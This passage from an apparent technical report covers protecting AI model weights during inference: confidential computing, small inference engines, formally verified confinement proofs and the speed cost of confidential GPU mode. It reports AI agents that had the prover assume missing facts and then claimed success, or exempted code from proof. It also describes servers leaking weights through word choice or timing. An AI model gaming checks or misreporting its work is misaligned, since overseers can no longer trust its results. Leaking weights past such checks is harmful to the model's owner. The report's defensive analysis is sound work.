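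Red Hat worked with Tinfoil's open-source project on a similar arrangement for companies that want to run their models on someone else's servers. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the model's owner packs encrypted weights in a container image and releases the key after checking the enclave's attestation. The design uses Kata Containers, as NVIDIA's small guest does, and protects the weights from cloud administrators. Red Hat presents it as exploratory work, not a supported product.

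*OpenPcc* (2026) describes a prototype that anyone could run on Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Its inference machine runs Debian 13 with Linux 6.12, NVIDIA's driver, CUDA 13.2 and vLLM. The image leaves out some of the guest's user space (the shell, SSH, privileged accounts and the package manager) but keeps everything else. A separate gateway forwards encrypted requests and holds no keys. The tests used Llama 3, whose weights are public, and the threat model covers only prompts and answers.

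The paper's main advantage over the company systems is that outsiders can rebuild the image from public source, apart from NVIDIA's closed parts. Some details show how much the approvers of such a system would still have to check:

- The client accepts an Intel platform whose status is "OutOfDate", which means that it lacks current security updates. This resembles the old-firmware weakness that Trail of Bits had Meta fix.
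- The security analysis relies on measurements of the firmware, kernel and application. In the description of the client, the only CPU measurement named is the one for the virtual firmware.
- The tests ran vLLM 0.8.5, a release from April 2025, on a system described in June 2026. Unless someone adds the later fixes by hand, a perfectly reproducible build would reproduce a year of known flaws.

These are probably shortcuts in a research prototype. They were quick to find because the researchers documented what the client checks, which companies seldom do in such detail.

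| System | Secret it was built to protect | Inference software | Does it keep weights from the developer's own staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC, own chips | user data | Apple's own | not a stated aim |
| Apple PCC, Google Cloud | user data | on NVIDIA GPUs, details unpublished | not a stated aim |
| Google Private AI Compute | user data | Google's own, on TPUs | not a stated aim, though insiders are the main threat |
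| Meta Private Processing | user data | on NVIDIA GPUs | not a stated aim |
| Tinfoil | user data and the identity of the model | unmodified vLLM | no, but encryption can keep them from Tinfoil |
| OpenPcc | user data | vLLM | no |

### How small the engine itself can be

A program that only runs a language model can be remarkably short. The arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying large matrices in a fixed order, and most of vLLM's and PyTorch's code exists to support many models, many chips and many simultaneous users. Several open projects show how much of it a single model can do without:

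| Engine | Size of the code | What it omits | NVIDIA software it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama2.c, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy | about 700 lines of C | GPUs, simultaneous users, most model designs | none, since it runs on the CPU |
| llm.c, also by Karpathy | about 1,000 lines for the original CPU version | any kind of server, since its purpose is training GPT-2 | CUDA and cuBLAS, in the GPU version |
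| tinygrad | just under 8,000 lines in May 2024, more since | tests and the definitions of particular models | can bypass the CUDA user-mode driver, but not the GPU firmware |
| llama.cpp | many times larger than the others | much less, since it has its own server and supports many models and chips | the CUDA runtime, when it uses an NVIDIA GPU |

One person could read llama2.c in an afternoon and tinygrad's 2024 version in about 40 hours, while PyTorch would take years. Having a second person read either of the smaller codebases would take little extra effort.

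An engine's line count omits the code it calls. A short GPU program that passes its matrices to cuBLAS still depends on a closed library that reads the weights in plaintext. tinygrad removes more of these dependencies than the others by generating its own GPU kernels and sending commands to NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver without going through CUDA. It has relied on NVIDIA's compiler to translate those kernels, so the compiler would be part of the TCB. The driver modules, the closed firmware and the guest's Linux kernel remain in the TCB of any engine that uses an NVIDIA GPU inside a CVM.

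The missing features also matter more for serving a frontier model than for hobbyist use. A frontier model runs on many GPUs that exchange partial results at each step, and a commercial service has to combine requests from many users. The code for these jobs handles the weights or runs beside them. But a developer that serves only a few models of its own needs just one version of each feature, so an engine of tens of thousands of lines seems a reasonable target. This is a guess, and none of these four projects tests it at scale.

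Hardware could take the same idea further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that researchers develop an accelerator that performs only the operations inference needs. It would have no general-purpose commands that could copy weights out, so approvers would worry less about a planted GPU kernel. Like Ascend-CC, it would have to come from a chip maker.

### RAND's design for a sealed data center

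In August 2026, RAND returned to the problem with *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which proposes whole facilities that would meet SL5, RAND's top security level. Unlike the company systems, this design lists model weights first among the secrets to protect, followed by algorithms and the data users send.

It divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that can physically carry signals in only one direction. A diode has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no software on either side can send anything back through it. Ordinary network connections carry traffic both ways even when the data flows one way, because the receiver acknowledges each piece, and a malicious program can hide information in the acknowledgements.

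An inference service needs at least one outbound link to return answers, and a slow link there would limit how fast data could leave the entire building. At one megabit a second, or about 31,000 tokens of text a second, sending out 1 TB of weights would take 93 days, even if the thief used the whole capacity and controlled every server. Stretching the theft to five years would require limiting the link to about 6 kB a second, or some 1,600 tokens, which would serve around 50 people receiving answers at 30 tokens a second. These rates are illustrative and do not come from RAND. The approach is attractive because the limit would not depend on a central counter or any other software that the approvers have to trust.

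RAND also calls for minimal, purpose-built features and fixed software. Fixed software removes one of the reviewers' worst problems, since a group that takes three years to read a stack would finish while that version was still in use. Thiergart and colleagues take a milder position in their SL5 draft, which allows code to run in the weight enclaves only by exception, after testing and signing. The software can therefore change, but each change requires a decision. If someone finds a serious flaw in frozen software, its operators must also decide whether to change it, and they may have less practice at making such decisions.

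The design relies on formal methods, including machine-checked proofs, for its most sensitive components. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make such a building unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It judges that proven technology is enough to build one today. It advises interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, so auditors do not yet have a finished facility to examine.

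## Mathematical proof in place of reading

RAND's sealed data center relies on formally verified protocols between its parts. Formal verification means stating exactly what a program must do and proving, with a computer checking every step, that it does so for every possible input. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), few people can write such statements productively, so verification protects little besides kernels, compilers, cryptography and authorization systems. AI models now write many of the proofs, which could extend verification to other kinds of software.

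### Specification, code, proof and checker

Suppose a program in the model's enclave reads incoming messages, each of which should be a list of token numbers. Verifying it involves four things:

1. The specification states what the program must do. Here it could be: for any sequence of bytes, the program either rejects the message or returns at most 8,000 numbers, each smaller than the vocabulary size, and it never touches memory outside its buffer.
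2. The implementation is the program itself, in a language such as C or Rust.
3. The proof shows that the implementation meets the specification. For the loop that reads the numbers, it shows that the list is valid before the first pass and that each pass keeps it valid, so the list is valid after any number of passes.
4. The checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The proof tools Rocq, Lean and Isabelle all have one at their core.

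A false proof fails the check even if a careless engineer or a dishonest AI model wrote it, unless the checker has a bug. With some other tools, such as GNATprove and Verus, the developer adds annotations to the code and an automatic solver searches for the proof. This takes less work, but the approvers have to trust the solver, which is a much larger program than the checker.

A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, and a saboteur can choose a trigger that nobody will try. The proof covers the trigger too, because the specification applies to any sequence of bytes.

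### What the approvers read instead

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the kernel in 33 hours but would need about 8,000 hours for the proof. Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read it.

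An approver would instead read the final theorem, the definitions it uses and the assumptions behind it. The theorem for xv6 describes what the system can print. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The assumptions are that Rocq's checker is sound and that the researchers' model of the processor, memory and devices is accurate. The approver doesn't have to trust the compiler, because the theorem is about the compiled binary.

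The approver can skip the 85,000 lines that specify the kernel's individual functions. These specifications are steps towards the final theorem, and a mistake in one would normally make the proof fail.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes working this way on a larger scale. Hickey reports that he directed AI agents for five weeks as they built and verified a chain from application code to a RISC-V processor. He says that no person reviewed the proofs and that he focused on the statements, the designs and decisions about them.

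Specifications can be long, too. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust. Each task includes everything that one function's proof depends on. On average, that includes 498 lines of specification, more than all the ordinary code in the file. For a program that manages Kubernetes clusters, the average was over 2,000 lines. The approvers therefore save effort only if the specification is shorter, clearer or more stable than the code.

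Reviewers also have to watch for an author who makes the proof easier by changing what it proves. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, including cryptography and a client for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. When one agent couldn't finish a proof, it told the prover to assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned that, agents marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. Some code legitimately needs exemptions, so he couldn't ban them outright, and a person had to check them.

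Rocq and Lean can print every axiom that a theorem depends on, which makes a planted axiom easy to catch. A planted flaw in the specification is harder to spot. Anyone who can edit the specification or the list of assumptions is in effect an approver, and the other approvers should read those files as if their author were hostile.

### Proving that the weights stay inside

The approvers want to know that nothing derived from the weights leaves the enclave except through one interface. The usual way to make this precise is noninterference, which Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains with two small machines. Each has a public register, which an observer can see, and a private register, which the observer can't. The public registers hold the same value, so the observer can't tell the machines apart.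 If a program then sets the public register to 1 only for some private values, the machines may start to look different, which would reveal something about the private values.

For an inference server, let W be the weights, q the sequence of requests and r the random numbers that the server uses to choose words. Let Obs(W, q, r) be everything someone outside the enclave can see, including network traffic, disk writes and any memory the host can read. The simplest property is:

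for all W₁, W₂, q and r: Obs(W₁, q, r) = Obs(W₂, q, r)

In words, replacing the weights with any other file of the same size changes nothing an outsider can see. The logging routine from the earlier example breaks this property, because a different weight file would produce a different log. So does a subtler routine that writes "OK" to the log whenever a certain weight is positive. It never logs a weight, and a reviewer looking for suspicious numbers would probably pass it, but it leaks one bit.

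Unfortunately, every honest inference server also breaks the property. Its answers depend on the weights, or the model would be useless. The specification therefore needs an explicit exception, known as declassification. Let Ans(W, q, r) be the answers:

if Ans(W₁, q, r) = Ans(W₂, q, r), then Obs(W₁, q, r) = Obs(W₂, q, r)

Two weight files that give the same answers must look the same to an outside observer, who therefore learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal.

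The specification needs a second exception for encryption, because the host can see the encrypted weights on their way to the GPU, and different weights produce different ciphertext. It has to treat ciphertext as revealing only its length, which assumes the encryption is strong enough to hide everything else.

The theorem's value depends on how Ans is defined. Under a loose definition, an answer is whatever the server sends to the output interface, so the proof only has to cover the component that confines the server, not PyTorch. But a malicious server can still hide bits of the weights in its choice of words without making the theorem false.

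A strict definition requires each answer to be exactly what the model's arithmetic and a stated rule for choosing words produce. This rules out the hidden bits, but the proof must again cover the inference server, PyTorch and the GPU kernels, including how they round numbers, because a rounding difference can change a word.

A compromise is to prove the loose version together with a cap on output length. Suppose the interface passes only token numbers from a vocabulary of 100,000, with at most 1,000 tokens per request. Each answer can then carry at most 1,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16,600 bits, or about 2 kB, so stealing 1 TB would take at least 480 million requests. The developer would still need a separate limit on the number of requests.

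*A Design and Verification Methodology for Secure Isolated Regions* (2016) applies the loose approach to enclaves in general. Application code may release data only through a small runtime library. People verify the library once with proof tools, and an automatic tool then checks that each application's machine code follows this rule and doesn't corrupt the library. This is appealing for inference because a new version of the application needs only the automatic check.

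### What proofs have cost

The classic example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to basic functions such as separating programs' memory. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang et al., 2026) lists it at 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly, with roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. The original proof, published in 2009 by the seL4 team, took about ten person-years, or one for every 900 lines of C. At that rate, proving the 10 million lines in the earlier example would take 11,000 person-years, while reading them once would take 33.

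*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, a notice on the project's forum, reports that the company Proofcraft has since extended the seL4 proofs to cover confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors. This means that, under a published list of assumptions, an application on seL4 cannot learn another application's information without authorization.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has brought the same kind of proof to a commercial cloud. In December 2025 it announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component written in Rust that sits beneath its hypervisor. The hypervisor still creates and schedules virtual machines, but it must now request every operation that touches a guest's memory or registers from the engine, which checks each request. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines of Isabelle, and they had reached 330,000 by the time AWS made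 the engine generally available on its Graviton5 servers.

The proofs cover less than the phrase "formally verified hypervisor" suggests. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that they cover the calls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list PCI device management among the functions still to come. GPUs normally attach to a server as PCI devices, so these proofs would not yet cover the GPU connection.

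The engine also doesn't restrict what a guest sends out, so an inference server that logs its weights could run on it without violating any theorem. Outsiders have had to trust AWS about the proofs, though Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect them along with the source code.

### Proofs written by AI models

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a kernel three-quarters the size of seL4, in 102 days, including the time to develop their method. That is a little over half a person-year if both worked on it full time. Agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of the proof, and other tools generated the rest. The researchers supplied the plan and worked on the main specifications, and their prompts were about three times as long as their long paper.

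The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the seL4 team had to invent much of its method and seL4 now has a confidentiality proof, which xv6 lacks. But xv6 was not designed for verification, and its proof covers several processors running at once, power failures and the compiled instructions.

The agents' proof is also about ten times as long per line of code as seL4's. One reason is that the researchers had agents replace general-purpose proof steps with long, specific ones that the computer checks faster. Human proof engineers would have hated writing these steps, but their length matters little because nobody has to read the proof.

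The proof attempt exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One bug let two processes race for the same file record, so the system lost track of the record until the next reboot. Another left stale instructions in a processor's cache, which a new program might then have executed.

Models improved quickly on *VeruSAGE-Bench* during 2025. With a general coding agent, OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April, proved 17% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, proved 94%, at an average of $13.65 a task. Models also completed 33 proofs that the human developers of one operating system had left unfinished. They did worse when the researchers removed the lemmas (intermediate results) that human experts had chosen. Without them, Opus 4.5 proved 41% of the tasks on the hardest project, at $96 each.

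Specialized proof software may no longer matter much. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an ordinary coding agent does better on Rocq proofs than purpose-built systems.

Philipp's costs are the lowest, partly because he usually proved less. GNATprove confirmed that most of his software has no run-time errors, such as reading outside a buffer, but only some parts, including the AES encryption code, are proven to compute the right result. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of his time and €150 in model fees. He estimates that one of them, a key-exchange scheme called FrodoKEM, would have taken a junior developer 20 to 40 times as much work, but he calls this single comparison illustrative.

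| Project | Code | Proof | Effort | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 lines | about 10 person-years for the original proof | correct behavior, later also confidentiality |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | not stated | 330,000 lines, including models | not stated | correct behavior and isolation, for core functions |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines | 102 days, two researchers with agents | correct behavior, no confidentiality |
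| Philipp's collection | 77,700 lines | 49,280 automatic proof steps | 16 hours and €150 for three modules | mostly no run-time errors |

There is no reliable price per line for a full proof. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4 with an agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. It multiplies seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 proof goals by an average cost of $12.60 from another agent's benchmark results. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, so this comes to roughly $90 to $180 a line, compared with 43 cents a line for OpenAI's search for flaws in Linux. At the estimated price for proof, 10 million lines would cost roughly $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, so approvers would have to choose what to prove even if the price fell a hundredfold.

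### Which parts of an inference stack can have proofs now

The best candidates for proof are the small programs that control where the weights and the key can go. The encryption code is the easiest to verify, because others have already verified similar code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating production cryptographic code into Lean, where AI provers write the proofs.

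The key-release logic is also short enough to verify. Its specification could require a valid signature, an approved hash and a fresh random value before the service hands over the key. A service that met this specification could not accept an old attestation, which is the mistake auditors found in Meta's client.

Message parsing also suits proof, since message formats are easy to specify. Philipp's agents proved that their certificate parser returns fields that match the official format. A sandbox is harder to prove correct, but one built for a single inference server needs to support far fewer functions than gVisor, which has to run programs of every kind.

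These proofs give little assurance if the verified programs run on an ordinary Linux guest. A flaw in the Linux kernel can let an attacker overwrite a verified parser's memory, which the proof assumes nobody does. A developer should therefore start with the isolation layer. A verified separation kernel could run Linux, PyTorch and the inference server in one compartment, and the key handling and output interface in another. The separation kernel would also have to restrict which memory the GPU can read and write, because devices can bypass the processor's own memory protection.

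Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project, with funding from RAND's Center on AI, Security and Technology, to verify a piece of the Linux kernel itself. Galois and another company, Math, Inc., will each try to verify about 1,200 lines of deployed Linux code that implement the handshake of WireGuard, a widely used encrypted-network protocol. If they fail, they intend to document exactly what stopped them.

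The lack of source code for the closed parts of the stack doesn't rule out a proof, since the xv6 theorem is about machine code. But NVIDIA's CUDA user-mode driver is 28 MB, about 800 times the size of xv6, which compiles to 8,725 instructions, or at most 35 kB. Approvers would also need a precise model of the GPU that the driver controls, and NVIDIA doesn't publish a complete one. Without one, nobody but NVIDIA can write proofs about the GPU's firmware either.

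Many GPU kernels have public source code, but developers rewrite them for new models and chips. Honeycomb's validator can bound the memory that each kernel writes, but proving that a kernel computes the right answer is much more work. *TorchLean* (2026) lets users define neural networks in Lean through an interface like PyTorch's and prove facts about them. It can also run the networks on an NVIDIA GPU, but it doesn't prove that the CUDA software calculates correctly.

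A 2026 report also covers how far formal methods could secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) opened that report for public discussion in June.

### How a proved system can still leak

The most common failure is a correct proof of the wrong specification. In Philipp's SSH software, for example, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The mistake showed up only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In FrodoKEM, a routine was correct only for the smallest key size, and testing against standard values revealed the error.

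Experts make the same kind of mistake. Symbolic Software (2026) reports finding three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, including a wrong specification for one step of a key-exchange standard. Another of the firm's posts describes how libcrux produced different keys from the same input on different computers, because on some processors it fell back on an unverified routine. The firm is in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, so its general verdict on verified cryptography deserves caution, but the bugs are specific enough to check.

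A secrecy property is less prone to such slips than a cryptographic standard, because stating it doesn't require transcribing pages of formulas. Its weak point is Obs, the definition of what an observer can see. If Obs omits crash dumps, a server can write the weights into one and still satisfy the theorem. Approvers could test the definition by planting several kinds of leak and confirming that the proof fails for each.

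Hardware may also behave differently from its model. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the RISC-V processor model that the standard's organization has adopted. The model allowed one processor core to accidentally restore access to a page of memory after another had removed it. This blocked the proof because it made the modeled hardware behave worse than intended, and the model's developers agreed that the problem was real. If a real chip were less strict than its model, the difference would not block the proof, and the theorem would be wrong about the chip.

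Most specifications leave out timing. A server can meet every condition above and still reveal one bit of the weights by answering a little later than usual. Philipp tested his cryptographic code for timing differences but did not prove their absence. To include timing, the approvers would have to add the time of each output to Obs, and the proof would then depend on how long the hardware takes. *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary hardware isolates programs too weakly for this, and that enclaves need suitable hardware support. It is easier to have the output interface release tokens on a fixed schedule, which hides most of the variation.

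The strongest practical objection to proofs used to be that updates break them. Whenever the researchers changed xv6's source, the compiler chose different instructions and moved addresses, which broke proofs throughout the project. An agent repaired them within several hours each time, which is fast enough for a key service or parser that changes a few times a year. But if an update changes what the component is supposed to do, the approvers have to read the new specification as carefully as the first one.

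An urgent security fix may also have to wait for its proof. If the approvers allow unproved images in an emergency, a saboteur can get a flawed image approved by waiting for an emergency or causing one.

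## What a smaller stack costs

Running a model in an enclave slows it somewhat, even with the usual software. Replacing that software with something small enough to review can slow the model further, remove features and take years of engineers' time. Several groups measured the enclave's slowdown in 2026. Few have measured the effects of replacing the software, so estimates of them rest on more assumptions.

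### The cost of confidential mode

Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai ran the most tightly controlled tests, described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. On one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, they ran each test twice with the same GPUs, disks and model files, once inside a CVM with the GPU in confidential mode and once with neither protection.

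Confidential mode reduced the throughput (tokens produced per second) of MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. These figures are medians of five runs in each mode, using a tuned version of SGLang, an inference server similar to vLLM. With the ordinary release of SGLang, the much smaller Qwen3-8B lost 34% to 39% on one GPU. A developer who needs 10,000 GPUs without confidential mode would need about 300 more to make up for a 3% loss and about 6,400 more for a 39% loss.

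That comparison mixes two models, and fixed delays affect a small model more. A single-GPU test is better evidence that tuning works. In that test, one patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the speed without confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid don't say what Confidential.ai sells, but a firm with that name probably benefits when confidential computing appears to add little overhead.

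### Where the speed goes

The GPU does arithmetic at almost full speed because data in its own memory needs no encryption. Delays occur when data or commands travel between chips.

Each command from the CPU to run a GPU kernel crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. With a model of 9 billion weights, vLLM sends about 185 such commands to produce one token for each user, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. A CUDA graph reduces this delay by recording a sequence of GPU kernels that the CPU can start with one command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates these steps without Python or PyTorch. In confidential mode, it took 2.41 times as long when it started kernels one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded the whole step as one graph.

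The server also has to copy each new token back to the CPU. Normally it prepares the next step while the copy runs. In confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. The patch that improved the single-GPU result moves this wait to a separate thread.

When several Blackwell GPUs are used together, the hardware also encrypts traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them. This encryption takes up 10% to 18% of the bandwidth, and software can't remove that overhead. Most of the performance loss occurs while the GPUs process the prompt, so MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its performance when answers had 256 tokens but only 1% when they had 2,048.

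Engineers disagree about which delay matters most on a single GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) traced vLLM on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, and attributed 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost to 1,138 small copies from the CPU to the GPU. They ruled out slow kernel launches, but Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to those launches. A patch for one cause may do little for the other, so developers have to profile their own servers before choosing a patch.

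### How other measurements compare

Most of the other testers also have a commercial interest. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* promotes its own GPUs. Verma and Drean, who wrote *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), work for Tinfoil, which serves models from enclaves. Yin and Wang's results also appear in Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), which promotes the company's confidential AI platform. One member of Schambach's team works only for a cloud provider, and two work for Scontain, which makes the runtime they tested.

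*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) is by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, which is part of Mozilla. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) is by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) is by Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM.

| Tester | GPUs | Model and software | Throughput lost |
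|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, stock SGLang | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned SGLang | 1–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, stock vLLM | 30–48% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, stock vLLM | 13–26% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, Triton with TensorRT-LLM | 26–42%, calculated from the time between tokens |
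| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 15% and 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | three models taking turns | 31–41% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower, confidential speed. The losses above are smaller because they are percentages of the ordinary speed, which makes them comparable with the other results. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues repeatedly swapped models in and out of the GPU, so their figure mostly reflects slow encrypted loading. That figure matters little to a developer whose servers each run one model for weeks.

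All the small slowdowns reported for Blackwell come from companies that probably profit from confidential computing. Two of those companies also published the large slowdowns for stock software, which makes the small ones easier to believe. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal speed matches its tests with long prompts, but with short prompts the loss reached 7.5%. The gap to the fastest ordinary setup could be larger, because the ordinary runs left off an SGLang memory option meant to speed up communication between GPUs.

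### Tuning adds trusted code

The fast results depend on code that the stock servers lacked. NVIDIA added a proposed change to SGLang and another to FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels. Asad and Grunseid used a separate branch of SGLang. All of this code runs where the weights are in plaintext, so a developer who wants to limit the loss to 3% has to include more code in the TCB than one who accepts 35%.

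In Yin and Wang's tests on Qwen3.6-27B, stock vLLM produced 3,550 tokens a second in confidential mode and 4,522 without it. Turning off asynchronous scheduling, which takes one command-line option and no new code, raised the confidential figure to 4,104. They put the remaining slowdown from confidential mode at about 1%, but that compares two servers with asynchronous scheduling turned off. The confidential server is still 9% slower than the fastest ordinary server.

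A patch of about 30 lines recovered more of the lost speed. In one run with 512 simultaneous requests, it came within 8.3% of the ordinary speed, though Yin and Wang lost access to the hardware before they could repeat the run. An approver could read the patch in ten minutes, but it moves work between threads, and reviewers often miss timing mistakes between threads. The approvers would need someone who understands vLLM's scheduler.

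Yin and Wang wrote a loader that copies weights to the GPU through several parallel connections, and it cut the loading time of a 120-billion-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4. This was the largest speedup, but the loader is also the riskiest place to add code because it handles every plaintext weight. A developer that restarts its servers once a month could reasonably accept the five-minute wait and leave the loader out of the image.

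### How fast a small engine runs

There is little published speed data for compact engines on data-center GPUs. The closest GPU comparison is in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* by Yang, Sonji and Jog, who ran Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 with vLLM and with Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular general-purpose library. With confidential mode off, vLLM was 2.4 to 6.0 times as fast as Transformers, depending on batch size and text length.

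Transformers also runs on PyTorch, so it isn't a small engine, but the test shows how much tuned batching and memory management speed up a serving engine. A compact engine that lacked them might be just as slow. If it were 2.4 times slower, the developer with 10,000 GPUs would need 14,000 more. Confidential mode would require far fewer extra GPUs, even with stock software.

Chrapek and colleagues included one compact engine, llama.cpp, in a test of Llama 2 7B on an Intel server processor without a GPU. Intel's extension to PyTorch, which the company had tuned for its chips, was fastest. vLLM took about 50% longer, and llama.cpp was slower still. The ranking is rough because the engines used different number formats.

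A smaller trusted base can be faster, though. Chrapek and colleagues also compared two kinds of CPU enclave: a whole CVM, and a single program running on Gramine, a small library that stands in for the operating system. Gramine lost 4.8% to 6.2% of throughput against an unprotected machine, while the CVM lost 5.5% to 10.7%. But Gramine was harder to work with, because an operating system function that it implements only partly can be very slow. This option isn't available for NVIDIA GPUs, whose confidential mode needs a CVM with the driver inside.

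A purpose-built GPU engine might also lose less performance to confidential mode than vLLM does. vLLM sends so many commands because it breaks its recorded graph at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. An engine for a single model could record the whole step. Asad and Grunseid's test program did this when its loss fell to 4%, but it was an imitation with a fixed batch of eight, and a real server has to add and remove users as it runs.

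### Which features a developer can drop

Confidential mode reduces the value of some features that a small engine would leave out anyway. In speculative decoding, for example, the server guesses several tokens ahead, often with a smaller model, and checks them together, which needs extra trips between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the performance loss on one B300 from between 21% and 26% to about 70%. The feature may still help some models, so a developer should measure its effect before leaving it out.

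Cache reuse is similar. Servers store intermediate results for text that many requests share, and move unused results to CPU memory. In Yin and Wang's test, fetching them back in confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off asynchronous scheduling reduced it to 413 milliseconds. A developer with enough GPU memory could keep the cache there and delete the code that moves it.

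Developers of frontier models need to serve them across multiple GPUs, and the usual tools for this work less well in confidential mode. That mode turns off multicast, which lets the switch between GPUs send data to several of them at once, so some fast GPU kernels need rewriting. It also blocks direct transfers between GPU memory and network cards, which services use to read prompts on one server and write answers on another. On the B300, host software sets up the routes between GPUs, and Yin and Wang found that the enclave can't attest that software or the routes. The approvers therefore have to rely on NVLink encryption, which should make misrouted data unreadable.

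New model designs cause a different kind of delay. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the model carried a running state from each step to the next, so the server could not prepare a step before the last one had finished. Supporting that model meant changing the server's scheduling as well as its arithmetic. Outside contributors often make such changes to vLLM, but the owner of a purpose-built engine has to write them, and the approvers have to read them before the model can go into service.

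Debugging also gets harder. In confidential mode, NVIDIA turns off detailed timing and profiling of GPU kernels because the timings could leak information. This also interferes with software that times several kernels to pick the fastest, so NVIDIA had to replace the timer, as did Asad and Grunseid. Developers who need full traces can use a debug mode on a separate machine with made-up weights. If they also disable crash dumps, as Google does, engineers may have to reproduce a production crash without seeing what was in memory when it happened.

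### The people needed

The tuning work needs few people. Asad and Grunseid built and tested their changes as a pair, as did Yin and Wang. But both pairs were improving engines that hundreds of others maintain.

A purpose-built engine of 50,000 lines would take roughly ten person-years to write if an engineer finishes 20 tested lines on each of 250 working days a year. If a fifth of the code then changes every year to support new models and GPUs, maintenance would take two full-time engineers. The team would probably need at least four or five people, since few engineers know GPU kernels, multi-GPU communication and scheduling equally well, and somebody has to be available in an emergency. These estimates rest on assumptions, not data from an actual team. AI models could write much of the code, but approvers would still have to read just as much.

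Reading the smaller stack would be cheap. Two people who each read all 50,000 lines at 200 lines an hour would need 500 hours in total. An AI search at 43 cents a line, the rate OpenAI paid to search Linux, would cost about $21,500, so the developer could afford to repeat it for every release.

A private engine doesn't get the outside scrutiny that vLLM gets. Researchers with no connection to an AI developer found several of the flaws in the usual stack, and they couldn't examine private code. Few people besides the engine's authors would understand it, so the approvers need to include at least one reader who didn't write it.

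### Freezing against patching

Once the approvers have read a version, any update brings in code that they haven't. The usual stack changes often:

| Software | Earlier version | Later version | Approximate pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.8 in April 2025 | 0.22 by June 2026 | 12 releases a year |
| PyTorch | 2.8 in September 2025 | 2.11 by April 2026 | 5 a year |
| NVIDIA driver | 580 series in October 2025 | 595 series by June 2026 | 3 new series a year |

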